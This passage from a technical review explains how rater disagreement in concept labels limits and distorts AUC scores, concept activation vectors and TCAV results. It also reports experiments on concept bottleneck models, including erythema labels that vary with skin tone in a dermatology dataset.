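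| Image labelled "present" | Image labelled "absent" | Share of pairs | In the example | Chance that the probe ranks the first image higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the concept | Lacks it | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 58.7% | A |
| Lacks it | Has the concept | ab | 2.8% | 1 − A |
| Has the concept | Has the concept | (1 − a)b | 4.9% | ½ |
| Lacks it | Lacks it | a(1 − b) | 33.6% | ½ |

Multiplying each share by its chance and adding up gives

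measured AUC = (1 − a − b)A + (a + b)/2

which rearranges to

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b)(true AUC − 0.5)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this relation for any a and b that add up to less than 1, in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. In the example, 1 − a − b is 0.559, so a perfect probe scores 0.5 + 0.559 × 0.5, or about 0.78. The table gives the same result, since a perfect probe wins all of the 58.7% and half of the 38.5% in the last two rows. No probe that follows only the true concept can score higher against this rater's labels.

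Pooling raters raises the score a perfect probe can get. If five such raters err independently, their majority vote has a sensitivity of 0.837 and a specificity of 0.991. Both a and b then fall to about 0.04, and a perfect probe scores 0.96. The same probe on the same images could therefore look mediocre in one study and excellent in another because the studies used different numbers of raters.

Studies sometimes use agreement between clinicians as the benchmark for a probe. One rater's yes/no labels, scored against the other's, have an AUC of 0.67. (For two raters who say "present" equally often, this AUC is always 0.5 + κ/2.) A probe that matches the raters as well as they match each other also scores 0.67. Dividing its margin over 0.5 by 0.559 and adding back 0.5 gives a true AUC of 0.80. This equals a single rater's AUC against the truth, but is still well short of perfect detection of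 the concept.

Label error affects the ranking of probes less than it affects their scores. The factor 1 − a − b is the same for every probe tested on the same labels, so the probe with the higher measured AUC also has the higher true AUC, apart from sampling error. Researchers can therefore use imperfect labels to find which layer of a classifier best encodes a concept. But the differences between layers shrink to 56% of their true size, and detecting them takes roughly three times as many images.

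Menon and colleagues mainly studied training. They randomly flipped labels in several public datasets, trained models on the altered labels and tested them against the original ones. On an email dataset, flipping 20% of the positive and 40% of the negative labels lowered the AUC only from 97.5% to 95.1%. With enough examples, training can thus tolerate a lot of random label error, but more examples do not raise the ceiling on a score measured against equally faulty labels. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) likewise finds that such training converges on the right ranking but that label error still affects learning from finite data.

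### When the correction fails

The formula and the two chances of ½ in the table hold only if the probe's score is independent of the rater's errors among images with the same true label. If the probe gives lower scores to images where the rater misses the concept than to those where the rater catches it, it will usually rank a caught image above a missed one, and the chance in the third row will rise above ½.

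That is likely when some cases are subtle. Suppose half of the 200 networks are obvious and half are subtle. The rater catches every obvious one and 40% of the subtle ones, so average sensitivity is still 0.7. The probe responds to every obvious network and nothing else, so its true AUC is 0.75. The formula predicts a measured AUC of 0.64, but the measured AUC is actually 0.73 because the probe and the rater miss the same images. A researcher who applied the correction to 0.73 would report a true AUC of 0.91.

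Raters with different thresholds produce this kind of error. In the dysplasia study by Mahmood and colleagues, some assessors counted mitoses only when they were abundant, and a strict threshold like this misses mild cases first. Whenever a yes/no label stands for a graded finding, the correction probably makes probes look better than they are.

A probe can also score above the ceiling if it learns what misleads the raters. Suppose raters tend to see an atypical network wherever hairs cross the lesion. A probe that responds to hairs as well as to the network would predict their mistakes along with their correct labels. In the running example, a measured AUC of 0.85 against one rater would be a sign of this problem or of a wrong estimate of the ceiling, though a probe can have the problem and still score below the ceiling.

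Error that varies between images doesn't always ruin a ranking. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) bounds the loss in AUC for some patterns of such error, but the bounds depend on assumptions about the pattern that are hard to check from concept labels alone.

### Why two raters cannot fix the ceiling

Correcting a score requires a and b, which depend on the prevalence and the raters' error rates. When two raters label the same images, their labels form a two-by-two table. If the raters are equally accurate, the table gives only two independent numbers, which are how often each rater says "present" (22%) and how often both do (10.6%). Two numbers can't determine three unknowns (prevalence, sensitivity and specificity), so many combinations of values fit the table.

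Each row below gives exactly the same two-rater table, and therefore the same kappa of 0.34.

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC ceiling against one rater | True AUC of a probe that scores 0.67 | Images that three raters would all label "present", per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.086 | 1 | 0.854 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 89 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 69 |
| 0.457 | 0.482 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 51 |

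In the first row, the raters miss no real networks but report many that aren't there. In the last row, they never report a network that isn't there but miss more than half of the real ones. Any ceiling between 0.70 and 0.85 is possible, and adding images doesn't narrow the range, so kappa alone doesn't determine the ceiling. The problem is worse if the two raters differ in accuracy, because there are then five unknowns and the table has only three independent numbers.

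Prior knowledge of the error rates is one source of further information. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses evidence about a standard test's sensitivity and specificity in this way. The answer then depends on that evidence, which would be hard to obtain for most dermoscopic findings.

Adding a second group of patients can also make it possible to estimate the raters' accuracy. When two raters label images from two clinics, their labels form two tables with six independent numbers, enough to estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity and each clinic's prevalence. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of tests for a bacterial infection in sheep and goats, lists the conditions for this design, called Hui–Walter. The prevalence must differ between the groups, each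 test's accuracy must be the same in both, and the tests must err independently. The second condition is doubtful for concept labels, because a specialist clinic with more atypical networks may also see more obvious ones, which raters are less likely to miss.

The images can also help estimate a rater's error rates. Menon and colleagues show that, under class-conditional error, the probability that a rater says "present" always lies between the false-positive rate and the sensitivity. In the running example, a good model of one rater's labels would therefore predict probabilities between 0.1 and 0.7, and its lowest and highest predictions would give that rater's false-positive rate and sensitivity. This works only if some images are unmistakable examples of each class and the model is flexible. A linear logistic probe is not flexible enough, because it can predict probabilities close to 1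 whatever the true error rates are.

### Why three raters can

With a third rater, the combinations that two raters' labels cannot distinguish lead to different expected numbers of unanimous "present" labels, shown in the last column of the table above. With enough images, a researcher could distinguish 51 per 1,000 from 69 or 89.

Three raters giving yes/no labels can produce eight patterns. The pattern frequencies must add up to 1, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. If the raters err independently given the true concept, the equations relating the frequencies to the unknowns have a solution. Here π denotes the prevalence, and J denotes a rater's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which measures how much the rater's labels respond to the concept.

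1. Compute the covariance of each pair of raters, which is the rate at which both say "present" minus the rate expected by chance. It equals π(1 − π) times the product of their two J values. In the example it is 0.106 − 0.22², or 0.0576.
2. Compute the three-way version, the average product of all three raters' deviations from their own mean rates. It equals π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) times the product of the three J values. In the example it is 0.0207.
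3. Divide the second quantity by the square root of the product of the three covariances. The J values cancel and leave (1 − 2π)/√(π(1 − π)). In the example this is 1.5, which gives a prevalence of 0.2.
4. Return to the covariances to find each J. In the example J² is 0.0576/0.16, so J is 0.6. The rater's overall rate of 22% then gives a false-positive rate of 0.22 − 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.10. Specificity is 0.9 and sensitivity 0.7.

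A second solution swaps "present" and "absent" throughout and makes every rater worse than chance, so the analyst must assume that raters usually recognise the concept.

With real data, the pattern frequencies contain sampling error, so the equations rarely fit exactly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a method for estimating each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answer. They intended it for patient records, and Silva-Clavería and colleagues used this expectation maximisation method for their consensus labels.

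The algorithm can start from the majority vote. At the rates in the example, it estimates an 80% probability that an image shows the concept when two of three raters call it "present", and 16% when only one does. When it then re-estimates the error rates, it counts the first image as 0.8 of a positive case and 0.2 of a negative one.

Dawid and Skene's method finds the best-fitting error rates, but it doesn't by itself show that no other set fits as well. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) gives conditions under which only one set fits, building on Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables. For a concept that is either present or absent, three independent raters are enough if each rater's labels depend at least partly on the concept, which excludes a rater who only guesses.

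The number of raters needed depends on how many kinds of image there are. If networks can be absent, typical or atypical and raters choose among those three labels, three raters still suffice, apart from exceptional combinations of error rates that have probability zero. If the raters answer only "atypical" or "not atypical", the theorems of Allman and colleagues guarantee that five are enough. These theorems also assume that the number of kinds is known. An analyst who assumes two kinds when raters' error rates differ between subtle and obvious networks is using the wrong model.

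### Shared mistakes

Independence given the true concept is a strong requirement. It means that, among images that show an atypical network, a miss by one rater doesn't make a miss by another more likely. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons why medical tests violate it: different tests often measure the same thing, and all of them may be more sensitive in severe cases. Both reasons apply to dermatologists, who look at the same photograph with similar training and all find a faint network harder to see.

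In an invented example of the problem, raters respond to whether a network looks atypical in the photograph, with the same sensitivity of 0.7 and specificity of 0.9 as before. Because of glare and compression, a quarter of the networks that look atypical are actually regular, and 5% of the other images contain a network that is actually atypical.

Three raters' labels would have the same pattern frequencies as in the original example, because the raters are independent given the look of the photograph. The calculation would return a prevalence of 0.2 and the same error rates as before, but those figures would describe the look of the photograph, not the lesion. A probe that follows the real network perfectly would score 0.70 against one rater and 0.82 against a majority of five. A probe that follows the misleading look would score 0.78 and 0.96, so the larger panel would widen its lead from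 0.08 to 0.14.

How much this matters varies with the kind of dependence. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,250 datasets of results from four or five medical tests in each of 36 scenarios. They took the patterns of dependence from studies of HIV, visceral leishmaniasis and childhood tuberculosis, and from an earlier simulation modelled on melioidosis, a bacterial infection. In three of the four settings, a model that wrongly treated the tests as independent gave biased estimates of accuracy and prevalence, and larger samples did not remove the bias. In the HIV setting, where only two tests shared errors, the estimates were unbiased even though the model fitted the data badly.

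Models that included the right dependencies did better, but they still overestimated the sensitivity of the first tuberculosis test by 0.11 to 0.13 in two of the three ways of simulating 2,000 patients. This bias shrank with larger samples. The analyst also has to know which tests share errors, and Okkaoglu and colleagues warn that the usual checks of model fit are unreliable for identifying them. With only three raters, model fit can't be checked at all, because the data provide seven numbers to estimate seven unknowns. Four raters provide fifteen numbers for nine unknowns, so a poor fit can be detected.

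A consensus algorithm can go wrong in the same way. In Silva-Clavería and colleagues' carcinoma study, expectation maximisation treats the dissenting dermatologist's pigment-network labels as unreliable. This is correct if the other three agree because they see the finding, but if they agree because they share a misconception, the algorithm penalises the best rater.

### What label error does to a CAV's direction

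The simplest CAV is the difference between the mean activations of images with and without the concept. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Navigating Neural Space* that their "pattern-based" CAV reduces to this difference when labels are yes or no. The effect of label error on this difference can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

Let μ₁ be the mean activation vector of images that truly show the concept, and μ₀ the mean of those that don't. Under class-conditional error, the images that a rater labels "present" are a mixture of the two groups, and so are those labelled "absent":

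mean of images labelled "present" = (1 − a)μ₁ + aμ₀

mean of images labelled "absent" = bμ₁ + (1 − b)μ₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

difference = (1 − a − b)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The same factor lowers the AUC. In the running example, a true difference of (3, 4) becomes (1.68, 2.24), which is 44% shorter but points the same way, so rescaling either vector to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). With enough images, the CAV could still be right even if raters were wrong about a third of their positive labels.

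Image-dependent error adds a second term:

difference = (1 − a − b)(μ₁ − μ₀) + c / (q(1 − q))

Here q is the share of images labelled "present", and c is the covariance between the activations and the label within each true group, averaged over the groups. The covariance c is zero when rater errors are unrelated to anything the layer encodes. Otherwise, the extra term usually points in a different direction from the concept and rotates the CAV.

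Suppose raters label erythema (redness of the skin) in 500 images of light skin and 500 of dark skin, and erythema is present in 100 images of each. Raters catch 90% of cases on light skin and 50% on dark skin, so their overall sensitivity is 0.7. Their specificity is 0.9 on both. The layer has two activations. The first is 1 when erythema is present and the second is 1 when the skin is dark; otherwise they are 0. Under the true labels, the difference in mean activations between images with and without erythema is (1, 0).

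Among the 220 images labelled "present", 90 (41%) show dark skin. Among the 780 labelled "absent", 410 (53%) do. The measured difference is therefore (0.559, −0.117), which is 12 degrees away from the true direction and points partly towards light skin. More images would make the estimate more precise but would not correct its direction. A majority vote of five raters with independent errors lengthens the vector but leaves the angle at 12 degrees, because when each rater catches half of the cases on dark skin, the majority vote also catches half.

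Most published CAVs come from a linear classifier rather than a difference of means. The result also holds for a probe fitted by least squares to the same images, where class-conditional error shrinks the weights without changing their direction. For other linear probes, it holds only under further assumptions. Menon and colleagues show that if the true labels follow a logistic curve, labels with random errors follow a compressed curve that levels off before 0 and 1. An ordinary logistic regression then no longer has the right form.

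Label error that only shortens the difference of means still makes the CAV's direction less accurate in small samples. Suppose a layer has 500 activations, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the true means are 5 units apart, and there are 100 images per group. Sampling error in the difference of means then has a typical length of about 3.2, which turns the CAV by about 32 degrees. With the labels of the running example, the expected difference shrinks to 2.8 while the sampling error stays much the same, so the typical turn grows to about 48 degrees. Refitting the CAV on new images reveals this turn because its direction changes with each sample, but refitting does not reveal a turn caused by image-dependent error, which stays the same.

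### Consequences for the TCAV score

Apart from sampling error, class-conditional error only multiplies the CAV by a positive number. This doesn't change the sign of any directional derivative, so the TCAV score stays the same. Low kappa by itself is therefore no reason to reject a TCAV score.

A turned CAV can change the score completely. Suppose a classifier's output does not depend on erythema and falls when the skin is darker, so its gradient is (0, −1) for every image. Along the true CAV, (1, 0), the directional derivative is zero everywhere. Along the turned CAV, which is (0.98, −0.20) after rescaling, it is 0.20 everywhere. The TCAV score is therefore 1, the maximum, even though erythema has no effect on the output. A turn of one degree would produce the same score. Refitting would not expose the error, because with enough images every refit would turn the same way and the score would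 differ clearly from those of random directions.

A classifier that relies on erythema is less vulnerable, because the 12-degree turn reverses the sign only if the classifier responds more than 4.8 times as strongly to darker skin as to erythema. In general, the sign changes only for gradients within 12 degrees of perpendicular to the true CAV. Few directions are that close to perpendicular in a layer with two activations, but in a layer with 1,000, a random direction typically lies within about 2 degrees of perpendicular to any given CAV. A small turn can therefore reverse the score of a classifier whose gradients have little to do with the concept.

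Pahde and colleagues demonstrated the effect on simulated two-dimensional data, using a classifier that was insensitive to the concept. When they rotated an unrelated source of variation, the sensitivity measured with an ordinary linear probe changed. They concluded that such probes can give arbitrary TCAV scores. In their test the probe turned because of an unrelated feature rather than label error, but a turn affects the score in the same way whatever its cause.

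To check the AUC, a researcher therefore mainly needs an estimate of how often raters err. For TCAV, it matters more whether those errors correlate with another feature of the image, and the researcher can check this only with a better reference label for at least some of the cases.

### Three views of the reference label

The calculations so far assume that each image has a true label. That assumption is disputable for a concept like "atypical pigment network", and what it means for a classifier to use the concept depends on what one assumes instead.

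On one view, each image has a true concept label, which raters report with error. Many clinical findings are physical structures. A pigment network's lines have the same width whoever looks at them, and a dermatologist who overlooks the network in a blurred photograph has missed something that was there. This view explains why clinicians ask colleagues for a second opinion when they think the first could be wrong, and why pooling independent raters helps. It also justifies correcting an AUC from 0.67 to 0.80. On this view, a classifier uses the concept if changing the structure alone would change the output, whatever raters would say about the image. It could even use the concept in images where most raters miss it.

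Labeling a pigment network "atypical" is difficult because networks range from regular to irregular, and nothing in the skin marks where "atypical" begins. *Measurement in Healthcare Research* defines a patient's true peak flow, the fastest rate at which the patient can breathe out, as the mean of all possible measurements. By the same definition, the true value of a yes/no label is the share of raters who would say "present", which is usually neither 0 nor 1.

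**The distribution of judgements as the truth.** If "atypical" means what dermatologists mean by it, the only fact about whether a borderline pigment network is atypical may be the share of dermatologists who would call it that, say 60%. The reference label is then that share, and a yes/no label discards information. For example, a majority vote gives the same label to a network that 55% of dermatologists call atypical and one that all of them do. Disagreement also matters clinically on this view, since a doctor may want to know that colleagues would be divided.

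In the running example, the shares are 70% for one group of images and 10% for the other. A probe that ranks images by these shares still scores 0.78 against a single rater's labels. This is the same score as before, but it needs no correction, because a probe that reaches it has captured everything in the judgements. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates this best attainable score from labels averaged over several raters. The bound on the estimation error has one term that falls with the square root of the number of raters per image and another that falls with the cube root of the number of images. Halving the first term takes four times as many raters per image, and halving the second takes eight times as many images.

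In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, the penalty for ranking two images in the wrong order is proportional to the gap between their probabilities of a positive label. If 80% of dermatologists call one network atypical and 20% call another atypical, reversing the two carries six times the penalty of reversing a pair at 55% and 45%.

On this view, a classifier uses the concept if its output changes when an image edit changes the share of clinicians who would report the finding, with everything else held fixed. The claim is relative to a group of clinicians, so it could be true for one hospital's dermatologists and false for another's. The most serious objection is that shared mistakes become true by definition. If clinicians overlook erythema on dark skin, this view implies there is less erythema on dark skin.

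An external measurement or outcome can settle questions that raters cannot. For example, a photograph with a scale shows whether a dot is wide enough to count as a globule. An instrument could record the redness of skin, and software could measure how much the lines of a network vary in width. Such a reference can expose mistakes that every rater shares, which no analysis of the raters' labels can do reliably. It also gives a precise meaning to the claim that a classifier uses the concept, which is that the classifier's output depends on the measured quantity. For example, the melanoma output might rise by a stated amount when the variation in line width doubles.

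Measurements have errors too. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* points out that diagnostic tests are rarely perfect and that some conditions have no reference test. Variation in line width is also only part of what dermatologists call atypical, so a classifier could depend on that variation without using the concept as they understand it. Researchers have to compare the measurement with clinicians' labels before giving it the clinical name.

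An outcome such as a biopsy result measures the concept less directly. Biopsy is a good reference for melanoma but not for an atypical network, which is only loosely associated with the disease. A probe trained on biopsy results would detect melanoma rather than the network, and a high TCAV score for it would show little more than that a melanoma classifier responds to melanoma.

The views can lead to different conclusions about the same classifier. Suppose a classifier detects erythema equally well on light and dark skin, while clinicians often miss it on dark skin. If each case has one correct answer, the classifier uses erythema, and scoring it against the clinicians' labels understates how well it does so. If the concept is defined by the distribution of clinicians' judgements, the classifier departs from the concept on dark skin because it responds to redness that most clinicians would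 not report. A redness meter could support the first conclusion, but only if someone has shown that the meter works on dark skin.

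## Experiments on models trained with disputed concept labels

In theory, random rater error weakens what a model learns from concept labels, while error that depends on the image can make it learn the wrong thing. Researchers have tested the effect of random error by deliberately corrupting labels. The best evidence on image-dependent error comes from a dermatology dataset whose labels vary with skin tone. Most of these experiments use concept bottleneck models, which learn their concepts from the labels, so label error changes both the classifier and any test of it.

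### Random errors added on purpose

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, used two public sets of photographs. CUB shows 200 species of bird, with 112 yes/no concepts such as wing colour, and AwA2 shows 50 kinds of animal, with 85 concepts. The species takes the place of a diagnosis. The researchers flipped each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability of 10% to 40%. The table gives the results for birds.

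| Concept labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Because each bird has 112 concepts, even a small loss in concept accuracy adds many errors. An accuracy of 96.5% means about 4 wrong concepts per photograph, and 85.4% means about 16. The animal classifier was less sensitive to flipped labels. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 82.3% with 20% of labels flipped, and to 41.9% with 40% flipped.

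The last column of the table shows the model's accuracy after someone replaces every predicted concept with the correct value. Any remaining mistakes must come from the model's second stage, which computes the species from the concepts. Park and colleagues trained that stage separately on the same flipped labels, so it had learned the wrong weights. With 40% of labels flipped, the model reaches 53.1% accuracy when given the correct concepts, which is lower than the clean model's accuracy without any corrections.

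The flips affected all concepts equally, but the loss of accuracy was concentrated in a minority of them. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average, which applies to about 23% of concepts. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest, so the susceptible concepts accounted for more than nine in ten wrong concept predictions. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most weight in the species prediction were all susceptible.

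An accuracy of 39.6% on yes/no questions is worse than chance, which is odd because 60% of the training labels are still correct. Park and colleagues suggest that flips make rare concepts harder to learn. If 5% of birds have a grey back, for example, flipping 40% of the labels marks 41% of all birds as grey-backed, and only about 7% of those marks are right. A model that defaults to "absent" will be wrong for the species that have the feature. Rare clinical findings would be vulnerable to the same problem.

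The "clean" labels in these experiments are also imperfect. The usual version of CUB gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compared these with annotators' labels for individual photographs and found only 82–84% agreement, regardless of how certain the annotators were. Because all photographs of a species share labels, the list of concepts also effectively identifies the species, which helps explain the 99.8% in the table. Clinical findings seldom determine a diagnosis this completely, so the losses may not be the same size in medicine.

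### Remedies for random error

Park and colleagues propose one remedy to apply during training and another to apply when the model is used. The first is sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, the algorithm moves the model's weights a short distance in the direction that increases the error most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours solutions whose error stays low when the weights change slightly.

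Species accuracy rose only slightly, from 50.3% to 54.2% with 20% of labels flipped and from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% flipped. The method helped slightly more on clean labels, where accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.0%, so it looks more like a general improvement than a fix for label error.

The second remedy, having an expert correct the concepts about which the model is least certain, worked much better. With 20% of labels flipped, ten corrections to randomly chosen concepts raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%. Ten corrections to the most uncertain concepts raised it to 82.0%, or 85.1% when combined with sharpness-aware training. With 40% of labels flipped, the combination reached only 12.4%. The corrections came from the dataset's own labels, so they were always right by the study's standard. A clinician who corrects a disputed finding may be wrong, and Park and colleagues found that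 wrong corrections reduce accuracy much more in models trained on flipped labels than in models trained on clean labels.

In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective instead. The standard objective treats every label as correct. If the model gives probability p to the dataset's label, each training step pushes the prediction towards that label with a strength proportional to 1 − p.

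The proposed alternative, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), assumes only that the dataset's label is better than the model's own guess. It samples a guess from the model's predicted probabilities and updates the model only if the guess differs from the label. If the model gives the label probability p, the guess differs with probability 1 − p, so the average update is proportional to (1 − p)². At p = 0.5, this halves the average update from 0.5 to 0.25.

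Penaloza and colleagues prove that label errors distort CPO's updates less than they distort standard ones. However, the proof relies on CPO's updates being smaller, and halving the standard objective would also meet that condition. The formula for the average update is more informative. Suppose that 90% of the labels for one kind of image are "present". Standard training settles at a predicted probability of 0.9. Under CPO, the updates toward "present" and "absent" balance when 0.9(1 − p)² = 0.1p², where p is the predicted probability, which gives p = 0.75. CPO thus makes the model less confident, and Penaloza and colleagues did find that their models' predictions were more uncertain for ambiguous concepts.

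CPO generally limited the decline in concept and class prediction performance when concept labels in CUB, AwA2 and a set of celebrity faces were flipped with probabilities of 0.1 to 0.4. In a more realistic test on birds, the flip rate depended on the annotator's confidence, from 10% for the most confident labels to 40% for the least confident. Species accuracy in that test was 79.3% with CPO and 73.3% with the standard objective.

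Another test changed labels within groups of related concepts, as when an annotator mistakes red wings for brown ones. The table shows the results for birds.

| Chance of altering a group | Standard: species accuracy | Standard: concept AUC | CPO: species accuracy | CPO: concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.1% | 0.914 | 79.6% | 0.941 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 0.851 | 79.3% | 0.893 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 0.757 | 78.4% | 0.804 |
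| 40% | 68.2% | 0.652 | 78.0% | 0.695 |

### Accurate diagnoses from inaccurate concepts

With CPO, species accuracy hardly changed as the labels got worse, but concept AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.70, so the model's predictions of the bird's features were no longer reliable.

Joint training probably explains the difference. Penaloza and colleagues trained both stages of the model together, so the correct species labels also shaped the concept predictions. The first stage's "grey back" output can then encode anything that helps identify the species. Park and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained the stages jointly. On the animal photographs, flipping 40% of the concept labels lowered concept accuracy from 77.8% to 57.4%, but class accuracy only from 88.8% to 81.7%. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) also reports a larger drop in concept accuracy than in class accuracy for most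 of its models when 60% of the concept labels were corrupted.

The concept slots of a model trained with disputed concept labels do not measure the concepts they are named after. High diagnostic accuracy is therefore not evidence that a bottleneck model has learned its concepts.

Consistent errors in concept labels can do less harm to the diagnosis than random ones. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assign concept labels to each bird species rather than to each photograph. Its labels matched the human ones only 21.8% of the time, yet a model trained on them identified 68.5% of birds correctly. Flipping 10% of the human labels at random had lowered accuracy to 57.7%. ChatGPT's mistakes were probably the same for every bird of a species, and a wrong but consistent label still helps to tell species apart.

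### Erythema labels and skin tone

Clinicians' errors can be consistent too. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for consistent errors in SkinCon, a dataset that labels 3,230 clinical photographs for 48 dermatological concepts. Erythema is harder to see on dark skin, where it contrasts less with the surrounding colour and often looks violet or dusky, so annotators who work from photographs might miss it.

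A simple comparison of light and dark skin could mislead, because the two groups of photographs may show different diseases. Li and colleagues removed near-duplicate images and then fitted a logistic regression that compares images of the same disease:

log odds of an erythema label = α_d + βD

Here D is 1 for dark skin and 0 for light skin. Each disease d has its own constant α_d, which accounts for how often that disease gets an erythema label. The coefficient β is the shift in log-odds for dark skin, assumed to be the same for all diseases, and e^β is the odds ratio. The calculation includes only diseases that have at least ten images, both skin tones, and images with and without the label.

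The odds of an erythema label on dark skin were 0.17 times those on light skin (95% interval 0.08 to 0.23). For example, if annotators reported erythema in 60% of the light-skin images of a disease, this ratio would imply about 20% of the dark-skin images. Papules and scale, two findings that do not depend on colour, showed no clear difference. Labels for hyperpigmentation (odds ratio 6.19) and hypopigmentation (4.50) were more likely on dark skin. A second set of skin-tone labels gave similar results.

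The labels could be correct despite these ratios, because patients with the same disease may differ in its stage or treatment, and pigment changes are more common after inflammation in darker skin. Poor visibility is the most plausible explanation for the erythema ratio, but Li and colleagues could not confirm it.

They tried to test whether SkinCon's annotators had overlooked erythema on dark skin by using SkinCAP, a set of dermatologist-checked captions for the same photographs. If the annotators had overlooked it, then among images SkinCon labels "absent", the captions should mention erythema more often for dark skin than for light skin. The odds ratio was 0.93, but it came from only 109 images and its interval ran from 0.16 to 1.81. More data of this kind might not help. The dermatologists who checked the captions saw the same photographs and may have missed the same signs, so the captions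 cannot show which labels are wrong.

Li and colleagues then trained a bottleneck model on the SkinCon labels and applied it to unseen images. Its predictions had an odds ratio of 0.25 for erythema, compared with 0.17 for the labels. Part of this gap may come from comparing probabilities with yes/no labels, because the ratio was also 0.17 when they converted the predictions to yes or no. The model did not receive the patients' skin type, so it must have learned the pattern from the images.

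The model may have learned from the labels to predict less erythema on dark skin, or faint redness may be as hard for it to detect as it is for people. Training the same model on better labels would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues had no such labels.

### Label-error detectors

Software for finding wrong labels usually looks for conflict between a label and a trained model. Li and colleagues tested three methods.

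- Confident learning uses a model trained without the image in question. It treats a label as suspect if that model gives it a low probability.
- The area under the margin measures how strongly the model favours the given label over the alternative, averaged over the course of training.
- Evidential uncertainty measures how little evidence the model has for its prediction, whatever the label says.

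The test used images labeled in SkinCon as lacking a concept. A good detector should rank images whose captions mention the concept above the others. Li and colleagues compared the detectors with a baseline that does not use the image itself. It scores each image by how often SkinCon images of the same disease are labeled with the concept.

| Images labelled "absent" | Captions that mention the concept | Disease-only baseline: AUC | Area under the margin: AUC | Confident learning: AUC | Evidential uncertainty: AUC |
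|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erythema, all skin tones | 188 of 643 | 0.723 | 0.646 | 0.633 | 0.483 |
| Erythema, dark skin | 37 of 121 | 0.618 | 0.517 | 0.474 | 0.455 |
| Erythema, light skin | 83 of 273 | 0.760 | 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.486 |
| Hyperpigmentation | 42 of 1,604 | 0.749 | 0.751 | 0.672 | 0.664 |

All three detectors did worse than the baseline on erythema. This is probably because the model learned to miss faint redness, so its predictions match labels that miss it too and the detectors have no conflict to find. Confident learning assumes that the chance of a label error depends only on the true class, and omissions caused by poor visibility violate that assumption.

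The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about skin tone. The detectors also trailed the baseline on light skin, so tone cannot be the whole explanation. The captions may also favour the baseline. The dermatologists who wrote them proposed diagnoses too, and may have mentioned erythema because they expected it in that disease rather than because they saw it.

The direction of the detectors' suggestions is more worrying because it differs by skin tone. Confident learning flagged "present" labels for erythema 3.0 to 4.3 times as often on dark skin as on light skin, and "absent" labels 0.41 to 0.55 times as often. Someone who followed these suggestions would delete erythema labels mainly on dark skin and add them mainly on light skin. If the original labels already omit erythema on dark skin, the cleaning would make that omission worse. The overall flag rate would not reveal this, because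 the two differences partly cancel out.

### Training on the spread of opinions

Researchers can also keep the annotators' disagreement instead of trying to remove it, as Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2024) did in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how far its glands have lost their normal structure, and assign areas of tissue to Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5. In the study, 54 pathologists from ten countries helped build a dataset of 1,015 tissue images. Three of them marked each image with the findings that explained its Gleason pattern.

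The labels have three levels. Each Gleason pattern has several explanations, such as "poorly formed glands", and most explanations cover more detailed sub-explanations. The table shows how often the three pathologists agreed on how to label a pixel of tissue.

| Level of detail | Pixels with a unique majority label | Pixels on which all three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Gleason patterns | 97.54% | 61.30% |
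| Explanations | 86.41% | 45.35% |
| Sub-explanations | 67.76% | 29.96% |

Some decline in agreement is inevitable, because two pathologists who choose the same sub-explanation automatically agree on the explanation and the pattern above it. The table also overstates how well the pathologists would have agreed on patterns independently, because they saw which Gleason pattern earlier graders had assigned to each area, although they could disagree with it. But the basal cell carcinoma study found a similar gap between diagnosis and criteria without giving its dermatologists such a hint.

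A majority vote discards much of this information. If two pathologists mark a pixel as "poorly formed glands" and the third as "individual glands", the vote keeps only the first label. If all three differ, there is no majority and the pixel is excluded from training, which happened to 13.59% of pixels at the level of explanations. A soft label records the first case as ⅔ and ⅓, and the second as ⅓ for each label.

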